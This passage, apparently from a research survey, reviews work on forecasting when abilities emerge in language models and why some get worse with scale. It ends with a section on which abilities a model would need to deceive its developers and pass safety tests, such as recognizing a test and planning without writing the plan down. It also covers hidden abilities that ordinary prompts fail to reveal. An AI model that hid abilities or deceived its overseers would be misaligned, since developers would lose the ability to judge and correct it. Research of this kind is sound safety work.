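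The model learned a concept faster when its signal was stronger, even with the same number of examples, so counting examples would not have predicted the difference. Learning a concept with a stronger signal reduces the loss more on each example. The simplest version of the theory of quanta leaves this out because it assumes that every quantum reduces the loss by the same amount each time it is useful.

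Concept signal also influenced the model's mistakes during training. When size had a stronger signal than color, the model at first responded to a request for a small blue circle with something like a small red one. Its path through concept space headed toward this familiar picture and then turned sharply toward the right answer. Park and colleagues reproduced the shape of these paths with simple equations, but the equations take the times at which the model learns each concept as inputs, so they don't predict when the turn will happen.

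### Abilities that ordinary prompts miss

Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already draw a small blue circle at the turn, even though it was still getting the picture wrong. They tried two other ways to make it draw one. In the first, they exaggerated the color in the prompt, for instance by asking for a stronger blue than they wanted. In the second, they adjusted the model's internal activations along the directions for "blue" and "small".

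Both methods worked from about 6,000 training steps in all five runs. Ordinary prompts began to work at about 8,000 steps in some runs and never worked in others. The exaggerated prompts failed before step 6,000, so something in the model must have changed, even if those prompts make the model's task easier. The researchers also put the prompt-reading part of the fully trained model into earlier versions. In runs where ordinary prompts eventually worked, this brought out the ability from about the same step as the other methods. The rest of training apparently taught the model to connect the prompt to an ability it already had.

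The gap can be much larger. Park and colleagues trained a model on celebrity photographs that included no women wearing hats. Ordinary prompts never produced such images in 2 million training steps, although adjusting the model's activations worked from about 500,000. Incomplete captions can also hide an ability. When half the captions for red triangles left out the word "red", exaggerated prompts for a blue triangle worked after about 1,000 steps, while ordinary prompts still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

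Language models show signs of similar gaps. According to *The Kinetics of Training* (2026), a model needs about 1.27 times as much training to copy a string exactly and reliably as it needs to form the internal mechanism for copying repeated text. Broader use of context in ordinary text improves at about the same time as the mechanism forms, so the gap depends on which behavior researchers measure. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that transplanting attention patterns from a later checkpoint can bring out an ability in an earlier one. This is weaker evidence of a hidden ability, because the transplant may have supplied an essential part that the earlier checkpoint lacked.

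Prompt length can also affect whether an ability appears. In *ICLR* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B had to trace paths through an unfamiliar graph using only examples in its prompt. With enough examples, the model reorganized its internal representations, and its accuracy rose beyond what simple copying could explain. Its parameters never changed, but a tester who used only short prompts would have concluded that it lacked the ability.

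A forecast of a behavior's onset is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how people will test for the behavior. The difference between 6,000 and 8,000 steps hardly matters when a frequency estimate could be off by a factor of ten. The runs in which ordinary prompts never worked are more worrying, because a developer could conclude that a model lacks a dangerous ability and someone else could later elicit it.

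Hidden abilities might be easier to predict than visible ones. In Park and colleagues' experiment, the hidden ability appeared at nearly the same step in every run, while the step at which ordinary prompts began to work depended on the random seed. A theory of the training data might therefore be best at predicting when a model can first do something under the most effective prompting or intervention available. Predicting when users would notice the ability would require a separate forecast. But Park and colleagues studied very simple images, and they knew which concepts to look for.

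### What a forecaster would need to know about real text

In all these experiments, the researchers designed the data and knew its structure. *From Approximation to Emergence* generalizes percolation to any set of regularities a model might learn. In its account, a capability appears when enough compatible regularities connect. To make a forecast from this, someone would have to list the regularities and decide what counts as a connection.

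| Model | What it could help predict | What a forecaster would need first |
|---|---|---|
| Lubana and colleagues | How an onset shifts as a vocabulary grows | The relevant entities, properties and links, how often a model must see each link, and one observed onset |
| Brill | The slope of the average loss | Which inputs share a rule, how close the data are to the threshold, and how capacity depends on parameters |
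| Okawa and colleagues | When a combination of concepts appears | The concepts involved and a learning curve for each |
| Park and colleagues | Which concepts a model learns sooner | Each concept's signal, and how clearly prompts specify it |

Natural language would also complicate the percolation formula. In the artificial language, no property belonged to two classes, whereas in English "old" can describe plums, dentists and bridges. Such words are hubs that connect many others, which can lower the threshold and make growth beyond it more gradual. They would also create false chains. A model that had read about old plums, old dentists and ripe plums shouldn't infer that a dentist can be ripe, so it would need a way to tell useful links from misleading ones.

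Park and colleagues' model is hard to apply to text because it requires an equivalent of contrast between colors. Researchers can make a blue circle bluer and measure how much the pixels change. The nearest equivalent in text is probably how much knowing a concept improves the prediction of the next token. But measuring that for irony, say, presents the same problem as measuring it for alliteration, unless people can label the relevant passages.

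Lubana and colleagues suggest looking for such structures in Pythia's saved checkpoints, starting with abilities that require a model to combine similar kinds of knowledge in new ways.

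## Which onsets have been predicted in real language models?

The best-documented onset in language models is the appearance of induction heads. An induction head is an attention unit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a novel has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", an induction head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes a circuit of two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, copies information about each token into the next position, so in "Mrs Dursley" the position of "Dursley" carries a record of "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the second head attends to the position with that record and makes "Dursley" more likely as the next token. The circuit also works on random sequences of tokens, so it doesn't depend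 on memorized phrases.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and the models became much better at using earlier text in the same window. Before this change, their loss on the 500th token of a passage was less than 0.15 nats lower than on the 50th. Afterward it was about 0.4 nats lower, regardless of model size. Unlike most skills, this one improved enough to leave a small bump in the average loss curve.

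One-layer models never made this jump, because the circuit needs two layers. With a modified design that let a head attend to a mixture of each token and the one before it, one-layer models made the jump too, and deeper models made it earlier. Removing induction heads from small trained models took away much of their ability to use context. For large models, the evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is mostly correlational.

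### A law for the onset

Earlier studies had put the onset of induction heads at between 64 million and several billion training tokens. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that most of this variation comes from two training settings, the batch size B (the number of passages a model processes before each parameter update) and the context size C (the number of tokens in each passage).

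They trained GPT-2-style models with 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, using many combinations of B and C. Three models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads. The other 29 and six Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters gave 35 onsets. To find each onset, they showed the model a random sequence twice and measured how strongly its best head attended to the token that induction would copy. They fitted three straight segments to this score over the course of training and took the first bend as the onset.

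The number of training tokens at the onset, N, followed

N = T × B^0.63 × C^0.38

where T is e^13.26, or about 574,000. With a batch size of 16 and a context size of 1,024, this gives

574,000 × 5.74 × 13.9 ≈ 46 million tokens

or about 2,800 updates. Over three random seeds, models with these settings actually formed induction heads after about 3,200 updates on average, or 53 million tokens, so the law was about 15 percent too early. Among the six settings that the researchers repeated with three seeds, the error ranged from 2 percent to 58 percent.

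The correlation between predicted and observed onsets was 0.986, but this overstates how well the law predicts. Both onsets are measured in tokens, and the number of tokens is the number of updates times B times C. In the six repeated settings, B × C alone has a correlation of 0.98 with the onset in tokens (on logarithmic scales). A harder test is to predict the number of updates for models left out of the fit. When Aoyama and colleagues left out seven models at a time, the law still did very well, explaining 77 to 93 percent of the variation.

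Model size had no detectable effect on the onset. The models trained for the study cover a sevenfold range of sizes. The only evidence for larger models comes from Pythia, whose saved checkpoints near the onset are at about 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, so onsets that differ by almost a factor of two could go undetected.

The law may also fail for long contexts. At a batch size of 128, the largest contexts seemed to delay the onset to a later update instead of bringing it forward. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that finding the right token becomes harder when there are more candidates, but they haven't confirmed this.

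### What a frequency theory would expect

Anyone can use this formula to forecast an onset from two settings before training a new model. But the formula is a curve fit to earlier onsets. It includes no statistic of the text, and nothing in the structure of text explains why the exponents should be 0.63 and 0.38.

In a frequency theory such as the theory of quanta, onset depends on how often useful repetitions occur in the training text, so halving their number should double the time to onset. Aoyama and colleagues tested something close to this by changing the share of 64-token passages that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition produced a steeper rise after the onset and stronger induction heads by the end of training, but it had no significant effect on when the rise began.

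That null result deserves some caution because so small a test could easily miss a real effect. The correlation between repetition and onset was -0.64, the direction a frequency theory predicts, and the p-value of 0.12 implies that the test included only about seven models.

The effect of batch size is harder for a frequency theory to explain. At a context size of 1,024, increasing the batch from 16 to 512 passages moved the onset from about 53 million tokens to 426 million. The models needed eight times as many examples, even though the text came from the same source and copying was just as often useful. Counting updates instead of tokens doesn't remove the discrepancy, because models trained with the larger batch needed only a quarter as many updates. A theorist could correct for models learning less from each token in large batches, but would need to know the size of that correction before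 making a forecast.

Repetition did determine whether induction heads formed at all. The researchers trained 60 models on artificial text in which they controlled two quantities. Frequency was the share of tokens that had appeared earlier in the passage, and reliability was the chance that the same token followed as before. Along the boundary between success and failure,

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^-0.378

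For a model to learn to copy when 10 percent of tokens are repeats, about 37 percent of those repeats must be followed by the same token as before. If only 1 percent are repeats, the figure is about 89 percent. A model can therefore learn to copy from a rare but reliable pattern when it can't from a common, unreliable one. Counting repeated tokens doesn't measure this reliability. The requirement resembles the mixture thresholds for invented biographies, where models recalled almost nothing when the biographies made up too small a share of the training data.

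### Deriving an onset from sparse attention

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, derived an onset from the structure of a task. Sparse attention means attending to only a few tokens, as both heads in the induction circuit do. In their simplest task, a model receives T tokens, each a list of d random numbers, and must calculate an answer from a single token that is always in the same position.

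The model must learn both where to look and what to calculate. Its attention starts evenly spread, so the relevant token gets only 1/T of the weight and provides a weak signal about the calculation. Until the model has learned part of the calculation, it gains little by attending to the right token. Progress on each part then speeds up the other, so a long plateau ends in a sharp drop in loss. Solving the equations near the starting point gives, apart from a logarithmic factor,

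plateau length ∝ T × √d

In simulations, the plateau's length grew as T^0.99 × d^0.49, almost exactly as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that this length is inversely proportional to the number of times the relevant token appears in each sequence, and the simulations matched that too.

When Zucchet and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on a more realistic version of the task, the exponents changed, and the plateau grew as T^0.80 × d^1.29. The theory predicted that doubling d would lengthen the plateau by a factor of 1.4, but in the transformer the factor was 2.4. They traced the differences to the optimizer, the network's design and details of the task.

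They also trained transformers on a task that requires an induction head. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens, such as names and phone numbers, then repeats one name, and the model has to give the matching number. The time to reach 5 percent accuracy grew in proportion to the number of pairs raised to the power 2.25, so with twice as many pairs it took almost five times as long. The researchers suggest that the exponent is so high because two attention patterns have to develop together, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

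Repetition brought the onset forward in this task, by up to a factor of 4 when the tested token appeared several times in a sequence and by up to a factor of 2 when a few tokens were more common across the training data. Repeating some examples can also help a model learn the rest sooner, because it learns where to look from the repeated ones. The theory of quanta does not include this effect because it treats each skill separately. Too much repetition was harmful, however, because models could score well by choosing the most common value in the list, which failed on lists without repeats.

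These results seem to contradict those of Aoyama and colleagues, who found that repetition had no significant effect on timing and that onsets came after fewer updates when contexts were longer. Both can hold because the tasks differ. In the list task, a longer sequence adds distractions but still provides only one answer to learn from. In ordinary text, the model learns from every token, so a longer passage provides more examples per update and more repeated phrases. Forecasters therefore can't assume that an exponent measured on one task applies to the other.

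### Forecasts without a theory of data

For abilities more complicated than copying, some researchers have based predictions on weaker models instead of on the data. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when models would rise above chance on four tests, using only models that were still near chance. Models fine-tuned on examples from a test began to succeed at a higher pretraining loss than models given ordinary prompts. Fine-tuning on more examples moved the onset to still weaker models.

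They measured this shift with different numbers of examples, D, and fitted

loss at onset = k × (log D)^α + c

They then extrapolated down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. They fitted the curve to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and compared its predictions with onsets that included the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. On all four tests, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats of the observed onset. The range depended on the test:

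| Test | What it asks | Farthest successful forecast, in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects | 4.3 times ahead |
| GSM8K | Math word problems | 3.9 times |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | Questions about everyday knowledge | 1.9 times |

Unlike OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding, these are useful forecasts of abilities that had barely appeared. But they cover a much shorter range of compute. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI's forecast spanned a factor of 1,000.

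An error of 0.1 nats can also mean a large error in predicted model size. In a separate experiment, they used Llama 2 models to predict the onset of success on APPS, a set of difficult programming problems that even the 70-billion-parameter version almost always failed. They predicted the onset at a loss about 0.15 nats below that model's, which they converted to 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. By the same conversion, an error of 0.1 nats would change the predicted size by a factor of nearly three. They couldn't check the forecast because Meta had released no larger Llama 2 model.

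The method is also limited for safety work because it requires training examples of the ability in question, and fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples may not help much when an ability combines many skills. Snell and colleagues made all four successful predictions after the larger models existed, and they compared several formulas on the same tests.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared test performance with pretraining loss. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. On eight of their 12 tests, performance improved from the beginning. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K and a similar Chinese test for each), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, whether a model reached that loss by being large or by training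 for longer. The jumps remained when they scored the exam questions by the probability of the right answer.

Such a threshold could save a developer money. If a small model shows an ability at a loss of 2.2 nats, the developer can use the scaling law to predict which larger models will reach that loss and how soon. But a developer can find the threshold only after some model has shown the ability, and Du and colleagues identified theirs from the finished curves. The threshold also depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens, so a value of 2.2 nats doesn't carry over to another developer's models.

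It is odd that such different tests share a threshold. If math and professional exams depended on separate rare skills, a frequency theory would predict separate onsets. The tests may have a prerequisite in common, or four tests may be too few to show the differences.

Multiple-choice tests also make prediction harder, even for abilities that have already appeared. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tracks individual questions across five model families. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the right answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90 percent of questions. The share of questions with a correlation that high fell to 40 percent when the probability of the right answer was divided by the total for all the listed options,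 and it fell further when answers were simply marked right or wrong.

To predict accuracy on multiple-choice questions, a forecaster has to predict the probability of each wrong answer as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 3 percent and the most tempting wrong answer 2 percent, while a larger model gives them 6 and 8 percent. The right answer has become twice as likely, but the larger model gets the question wrong. The forecaster also needs the wrong answers' probabilities to predict the right answer's share of the total probability given to the listed options. That share is a better measure than the right answer's probability alone of whether a model knows the answer or has only learned the format.

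### Watching for an earlier circuit

The most careful onset forecasts so far are in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), which again studies induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues' law predicts the same onset for every run with the same settings. But when Howe trained 30 small transformers on an artificial language with identical settings and different random seeds, their onsets ranged from 5,650 to 7,400 steps.

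Howe predicted each run's onset from when its previous-token head formed. The two times had a rank correlation of 0.977, and the head formed a median of 975 steps before the onset, about 15 percent of the time to onset. A threshold on the training loss ranked the runs by onset time equally well but gave only 50 steps' warning.

Howe then predicted, with the rule fixed in advance, that induction would begin 825 to 1,125 steps after the previous-token head reached a certain strength. The rule was right 10 times out of 10 on new runs with a wider network and less repetition, and 9 times out of 10 in a different artificial language. The fixed delay failed when Howe changed the learning rate or batch size. A proportional rule, in which the previous-token head forms about 84 percent of the way to the onset of induction, held across 80 runs and was then right 5 times out of 5 in a new test.

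The previous-token head can form even when induction will not follow. It formed in all 10 runs in which Howe had made induction impossible to learn, in a language where knowing the previous token was useful for other reasons. Counting the head as a warning sign only if an early change in behavior occurred at the same time removed these false alarms. So even this forecast depended on understanding the mechanism and what else in the data made the head useful.

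Public models show the same order of events, but their checkpoints are too sparse for a similar test. At 1.07 billion tokens, Pythia models had a clear previous-token head and almost no induction, and by the next checkpoint they had both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, concludes that nearly all evidence for such early warnings is retrospective. Howe's tests are an exception, but they used tiny models, and their warnings come only after training has begun.

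### How the onset tests compare

An onset prediction needs a named behavior, a measure, a scale with an error range, and inputs available before training. In real language models, Snell and colleagues come closest to meeting all four requirements for complicated abilities, and Aoyama and colleagues come closest for a simple one. Neither group's method derives the onset from the training data. Derivations from data do best on artificial tasks, and most of them predict how an onset will shift, not when it will occur. In the table, a "yes" for the measure means only that the researchers used a stated measure. Howe also registered the measure publicly before training.

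| Onset test | Named behavior | Measure | Scale and error range | Inputs from before training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michaud and colleagues, parity subtasks | Yes | Yes | Relative times only | Yes, with frequencies they chose |
| Nam and colleagues, five parity skills | Yes | Yes | Yes, but no error range | Yes, with frequencies they chose |
| Minniti and colleagues, nested tasks | Yes | Yes | Relative times only | Yes, with frequencies they chose |
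| Cagnetta and colleagues, use of distant tokens | Yes | No pass mark | Relative amounts of data only | Partly, since one text statistic came from trained models |
| Gu and colleagues, recall of biographies | Yes | Yes | Relative frequencies only | Yes, from a separate loss curve |
| Huang and colleagues, inserted tasks | Yes | Yes | Order only | Yes |
| Lubana and colleagues, suitable properties | Yes | No pass mark | Relative times only | Yes |
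| Liu, Sun and colleagues, composite tasks | Yes | Yes | Accuracy at each checkpoint, typically off by 7 to 20 points | No, used the same run |
| Zucchet and colleagues, sparse attention | Yes | Yes | Relative times only | Yes in the toy model; fitted afterward for transformers |
| Aoyama and colleagues, induction heads | Yes | Yes | Yes, off by 2% to 58% in six settings | Yes, with constants from other runs |
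| Snell and colleagues, four tests of ability | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 0.1 nats | Yes, from weaker models |
| Du and colleagues, four tests of ability | Yes | Yes | A loss threshold, with no error range | No, read off afterward |
| Howe, induction in small transformers | Yes | Yes | Yes, within 150 steps in 19 of the first 20 blind runs | No, used the start of the same run |

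## Why do some abilities get worse with scale, and can these theories explain it?

On some tests, larger models do worse than smaller ones. Researchers call this inverse scaling, or U-shaped scaling if even larger models do better again. Both patterns contradict an assumption behind onset forecasts, that once models of a certain size have a skill, larger ones will have it too.

One such test, NeQA, consists of ordinary multiple-choice questions with the word "not" inserted. A model might have to complete "A beagle is not a type of" with either "dog" or "pigeon". Small models answer at random, so they get about half the questions right. Larger models have learned that a beagle is a dog but don't account for the "not", so they choose "dog" and score below chance. A model that also handled the negation would choose "pigeon", and the score would recover.

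### The Inverse Scaling Prize

NeQA was one of the winners of a public contest that McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran to find such tasks (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). Entrants could try their ideas on GPT-3 models. The organizers then tested the entries on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so that nobody could win by exploiting the quirks of one model family. People who answered a sample of questions from each winning task agreed with the official answers at least 98 percent of the time, so mislabeled questions don't explain the results.

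The contest drew 99 submissions, and 11 won third prizes. The organizers gave no first or second prizes, in part because many entries didn't show convincingly that the failures would matter in the real world. They proposed four causes:

| Proposed cause | Example | What larger models tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| Memorized text overrides the prompt | End "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy" | Choose "fonder" |
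| Imitation of human errors | If John has a pet, it is a dog. He has no dog. Does it follow that he has no pet? | Answer "no" |
| An easier task resembles the real one | NeQA | Ignore the "not" |
| Misleading examples in the prompt | Judge whether a bet was wise, after ten examples in which wise bets won and foolish ones lost | Judge by the outcome |

The logic task about pets is less informative than it looks because the right answer was always "yes". A small model that always answered "yes" would get a perfect score without using any logic.

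Performance can also fall as a single model trains. *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) tested eight Pythia models at eight points in training. The clearest decline was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Scores were lower in larger models and fell as training went on, with the fastest declines in the larger models.

### Recovery, and newer failures

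*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tested Google's PaLM models on the 11 winning tasks. The largest had 540 billion parameters and about five times the training compute of any model in the contest. As model size increased, performance was U-shaped on six tasks, improved throughout on one and still got worse on four. With one solved example in the prompt, performance on those four became U-shaped or flat. Some of these results are weak evidence of recovery, because the largest model often did no better than the smallest and each curve had only four model sizes.

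One task showed the opposite pattern. Models had to repeat or capitalize sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. They improved up to about 10^21 operations of training compute, then got worse as they began to obey the embedded instructions. Early improvement on a safety test therefore doesn't guarantee that larger models will keep improving.

Many of the original tasks are now easy for newer models. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini on nine of them. All three scored above 98 percent on the logic task, and most scores on the two tasks with misleading examples were nearly perfect. But these models differ from earlier ones in much more than size, including extensive post-training, so we can't tell whether scale alone would have been enough.

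Researchers keep finding inverse scaling elsewhere. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tested whether Qwen3 models could ignore stray instructions in reference text. Without step-by-step reasoning, the pass rate fell from 66 percent at 0.6 billion parameters to 38 percent at 235 billion. McKenzie and colleagues had predicted in 2023 that this kind of weakness would probably keep getting worse with scale. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) lists 13 kinds of question about images, including jigsaws and organic chemistry, on which a larger model did worse than a smaller one in at least three of four model families. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) finds inverse scaling on 7.7 percent of benchmark problems and attributes it to how the models respond to prompts, not to a lack of ability.

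### Longer reasoning is a different axis

Gema and colleagues mainly studied a different effect, in which the same model becomes less accurate when it reasons for longer. They asked questions such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant numbers. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these right with little or no reasoning, but only 85 to 90 percent with long reasoning. One question mentioned a board game, a video game and a 13 percent probability. After long reasoning, the model multiplied 13 by 2 and answered that there were 26 games. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that when the prompt contained distracting material, longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy on every benchmark it tested.

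Theories of pretraining data are meant to predict what a network has learned, based on its size and training. These experiments keep both fixed and vary only the time the network spends on an answer, so the results are not evidence for or against those theories. Declines with longer reasoning may also have different causes from declines with scale, because longer reasoning did not worsen performance on most of the contest tasks.

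### How can skills accumulate while scores fall?

In the theory of quanta, a larger network has every skill that a smaller one has, and skills only lower the loss. So as a network grows, its loss on any token of ordinary text can't rise.

That doesn't rule out a falling benchmark score, because the theory doesn't specify what happens when a network uses a skill in the wrong place. Knowing the proverb about absence helps a network predict text that quotes it, but lowers its score on a test that asks for a different ending. Quotations are far more common than such tests, so a network that minimizes its average loss should learn the proverb.

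A U-shaped curve can then result from the order of learning. McKenzie and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both suggest that models first learn a "distractor" task, such as naming the category a beagle belongs to, and only later the intended one. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a model knows the category in a share d of NeQA questions and handles the "not" in a share t, independently of each other. If it doesn't know the category, it guesses. If it knows the category but misses the "not", it answers wrongly. Its score is

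(1 − d)/2 + d × t

The same model's score on the original questions, without the "not", is (1 − d)/2 + d.

| Training tokens | Knows the category (d) | Handles "not" (t) | Score with "not" | Score without "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 billion | 40% | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| 100 billion | 80% | 10% | 18% | 90% |
| 1 trillion | 90% | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| 10 trillion | 100% | 95% | 95% | 100% |

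Both skills improve or hold steady at every step, yet the score with "not" falls by almost two-thirds before it recovers. While t is below 50 percent, learning more categories lowers this score. If the model had mastered negation first, the score would not have dipped.

A frequency theory could in principle predict the dip by forecasting when each skill will appear. But the forecast would also require knowing which skill the model will misapply, which depends on the test as well as the training text. McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody knows how to predict the scale at which performance on a given task will recover.

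The fall may be easier to predict than the recovery. In one winning task, the model must give an unexpected ending to a sequence like A, B, A, B, A. Induction heads would make the expected ending, B, more likely. In nearly all of Anthropic's models, accuracy on this task dropped sharply after about a billion training tokens. That is within a factor of five of when induction heads formed in Olsson and colleagues' models, close enough to suggest a link. If the heads cause the drop, Aoyama and colleagues' formula for when they form would also roughly predict when accuracy falls, but nobody has tested this.

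Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured copying and resistance to false claims in Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. They put a stray word such as "Calculator" before "The capital of Germany is" and measured how much this raised the model's score for "Calculator" as the next word. The average increase from stray words grew with model size, from 0.82 to 1.97. When they instead stated falsely in the prompt that the capital was Munich, the increase for the false answer shrank with model size, from 9.69 to 2.30. Each trend roughly followed a power law, and both trends also appeared in Pythia models. A developer could extrapolate these curves, but they don't explain why copying and resistance to false claims grow at different rates.

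Accuracy can also dip without a distractor. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to count, using many random seeds, and found that average accuracy fell and then rose as the networks got wider. The share of runs that learned the task fell and then recovered, while accuracy among those runs rose steadily. The theory of quanta doesn't predict this because it gives each skill a single onset.

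### Easy and hard questions

A test's overall score can also hide opposite trends on different questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted the MMLU exam questions into ten groups by difficulty and tested 56 models. On the hardest questions, performance fell with scale and then rose. On the easiest, it rose, fell and rose again. The overall score stayed flat at first because the two trends roughly canceled out, then jumped when performance on the easiest questions began to rise again.

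One of the hardest questions is which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. The right answer is from cold to hot without external energy. Smaller models gave this answer an average probability of 18 percent, and 29 percent to the answer that would be right without the "doesn't". This fits the distractor account. For the easy questions, Wu and Lo suggest that medium-sized models overfit, learning accidental details of their training data, and that larger models overcome this.

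Part of the pattern probably comes from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions, because they defined difficulty by how well the smaller models did. If the very smallest models guess, and the smaller models average worse than guessing on a question, then accuracy on that question must dip below chance as models grow. The curve becomes a U once large models can answer the question.

They also tried to forecast the jump by fitting separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only results from models too small to show it, and averaging the two. On three tests, this predicted the rise better than a standard S-shaped curve. But they had located the jump from the complete results and chose the shapes of their curves after seeing the trends. The method also doesn't use any information from the training text.

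### When the loss rises on ordinary text

A rising loss on ordinary text is harder for the theory of quanta to explain, because predicting such text is what the network was trained to do. *Paloma* (2023), a benchmark of how well models predict many kinds of text, compared the average losses of Pythia-1B and Pythia-7B on individual tokens (words and word pieces). The larger model did better on each kind of text as a whole, but worse on some words, especially less common ones. On some of these, such as "schedule" in one collection, its loss rose during training. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also allowed for rising losses when they fitted curves to individual tokens, because some tokens showed what looked like forgetting.

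Better prediction can itself raise the loss on some tokens. Suppose a small model gives "fonder" a 10 percent chance of following "Absence makes the heart grow", and "heavy" a 0.1 percent chance. A larger model that has learned the proverb gives them 90 percent and 0.01 percent. The loss on "fonder" falls from 2.3 nats to 0.1, but when a writer jokingly ends with "heavy", the loss rises from 6.9 nats to 9.2. Even a perfect predictor would assign the joke a low probability. The theory could allow for this if it averaged each quantum's benefit over all tokens, including those on which the quantum raises the loss.

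This may also explain some of Paloma's results, because the benchmark groups tokens by the word that came next. A small model that predicts a word too often will have an unusually low loss whenever that word appears. A cleaner test would group tokens by the text that comes before them. No model can beat a perfect predictor on average in a group chosen that way, so if the loss rose with scale, the larger model would have become worse at something.

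### AlphaZero and frequent endings

The best attempt to connect a decline to the frequencies in the training data concerns board games. AlphaZero learns by playing against itself, using a neural network to evaluate positions. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) counted how often each position came up in its games of Connect Four and Pentago. They found that the k-th most common position had a frequency proportional to k^-α, with α between about 0.8 and 1. Even random play gives a power law like this, because the number of possible positions multiplies with every move.

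As the theory of quanta would suggest, the networks had lower losses on common positions than on rare ones, even though the rare ones usually come later in the game and are easier to solve. But the loss rose smoothly from common to rare positions, without a sharp boundary between learned and unlearned. The exponents don't fit the theory either, because it sets α equal to a + 1, which would make a zero or negative here, and its formula needs a positive a. These mismatches may arise because Neumann and Gros use positions only as stand-ins for quanta.

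In two other games, Oware and Checkers, larger networks played better up to a certain size and then abruptly got worse. Players in both games remove pieces, so many different matches end in the same nearly empty positions, which are among the most common in the training data. In Connect Four and Pentago, where players add pieces, the most common positions are nearly all openings.

Larger Oware networks predicted endings better and openings worse. The largest one learned to predict openings early in training and later lost some of that accuracy. The loss in openings mattered more than the gain in endings, because a simple search can handle an ending with few possible moves, while a mistake in the opening can lose the game.

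The frequencies explain why a larger network would learn more endings, but not why it would forget openings. Neumann and Gros propose that it forgets them because the value of an opening changes as the program's play improves, while the value of an ending is nearly fixed. If so, the decline depends on the training process as well as on the frequencies. They also report that removing late turns from the training data doesn't solve the problem, and that Oware networks trained with different settings reached higher ratings.

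This explanation is mainly a description after the fact, based on two games with a decline and two without. It suggests a test, since other games whose endings converge should show the same decline, while chess and Go should not. It is less likely to explain the rising losses in Pythia, because the right answers in a fixed collection of text don't change during training. Reinforcement learning in language models is a closer parallel, because the model's own outputs change what it learns from.

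## Are the abilities needed for deception learned in order of frequency?

A model that could deceive its developers might pass their safety tests and still be dangerous, so forecasters especially want to know when the abilities behind deception will appear. *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, 2023) counts behavior as deceptive if the model systematically produces false beliefs in others and benefits from them. This definition doesn't require the model to have intentions, and it excludes ordinary factual errors.

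Deceiving someone for long probably takes at least five abilities. A frequency theory can predict when each one will appear only if someone can count how often ordinary text requires it. The entries below are informed guesses.

| Ability | How often text calls for it | When it would lower the loss | What someone could count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeling what another person believes | Very often, in fiction, gossip and court reports | When someone acts on a mistaken belief | Scenes in which a character is wrong about something the reader knows |
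| Knowing one's own situation | Text about AI is common, but little of it concerns a model that doesn't exist yet | Rarely, since people wrote most of the text | Documents about how developers train and use AI |
| Recognizing a test | Exams are common, tests of AI less so | On exam pages, where answers take a predictable form | Exam pages and accounts of AI tests |
| Keeping a false account consistent | Fairly often, in crime fiction and testimony | When a liar returns to an earlier lie | Lies that come up again in the same document |
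| Planning without writing the plan down | Often, but the plan itself isn't on the page | When the text follows a plan that readers have to infer | Hardly anything |

Of the abilities needed for deception, modeling beliefs fits a frequency theory best. If guests are hiding behind the sofa and Priya thinks she is alone, a model has to track what she believes to predict that she will scream when they jump out. The same ability would help it mislead someone. Awareness of its own situation fits the theory much less well, because knowing that it is a neural network doesn't help a model predict a recipe from 2009.

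### Misleading a burglar

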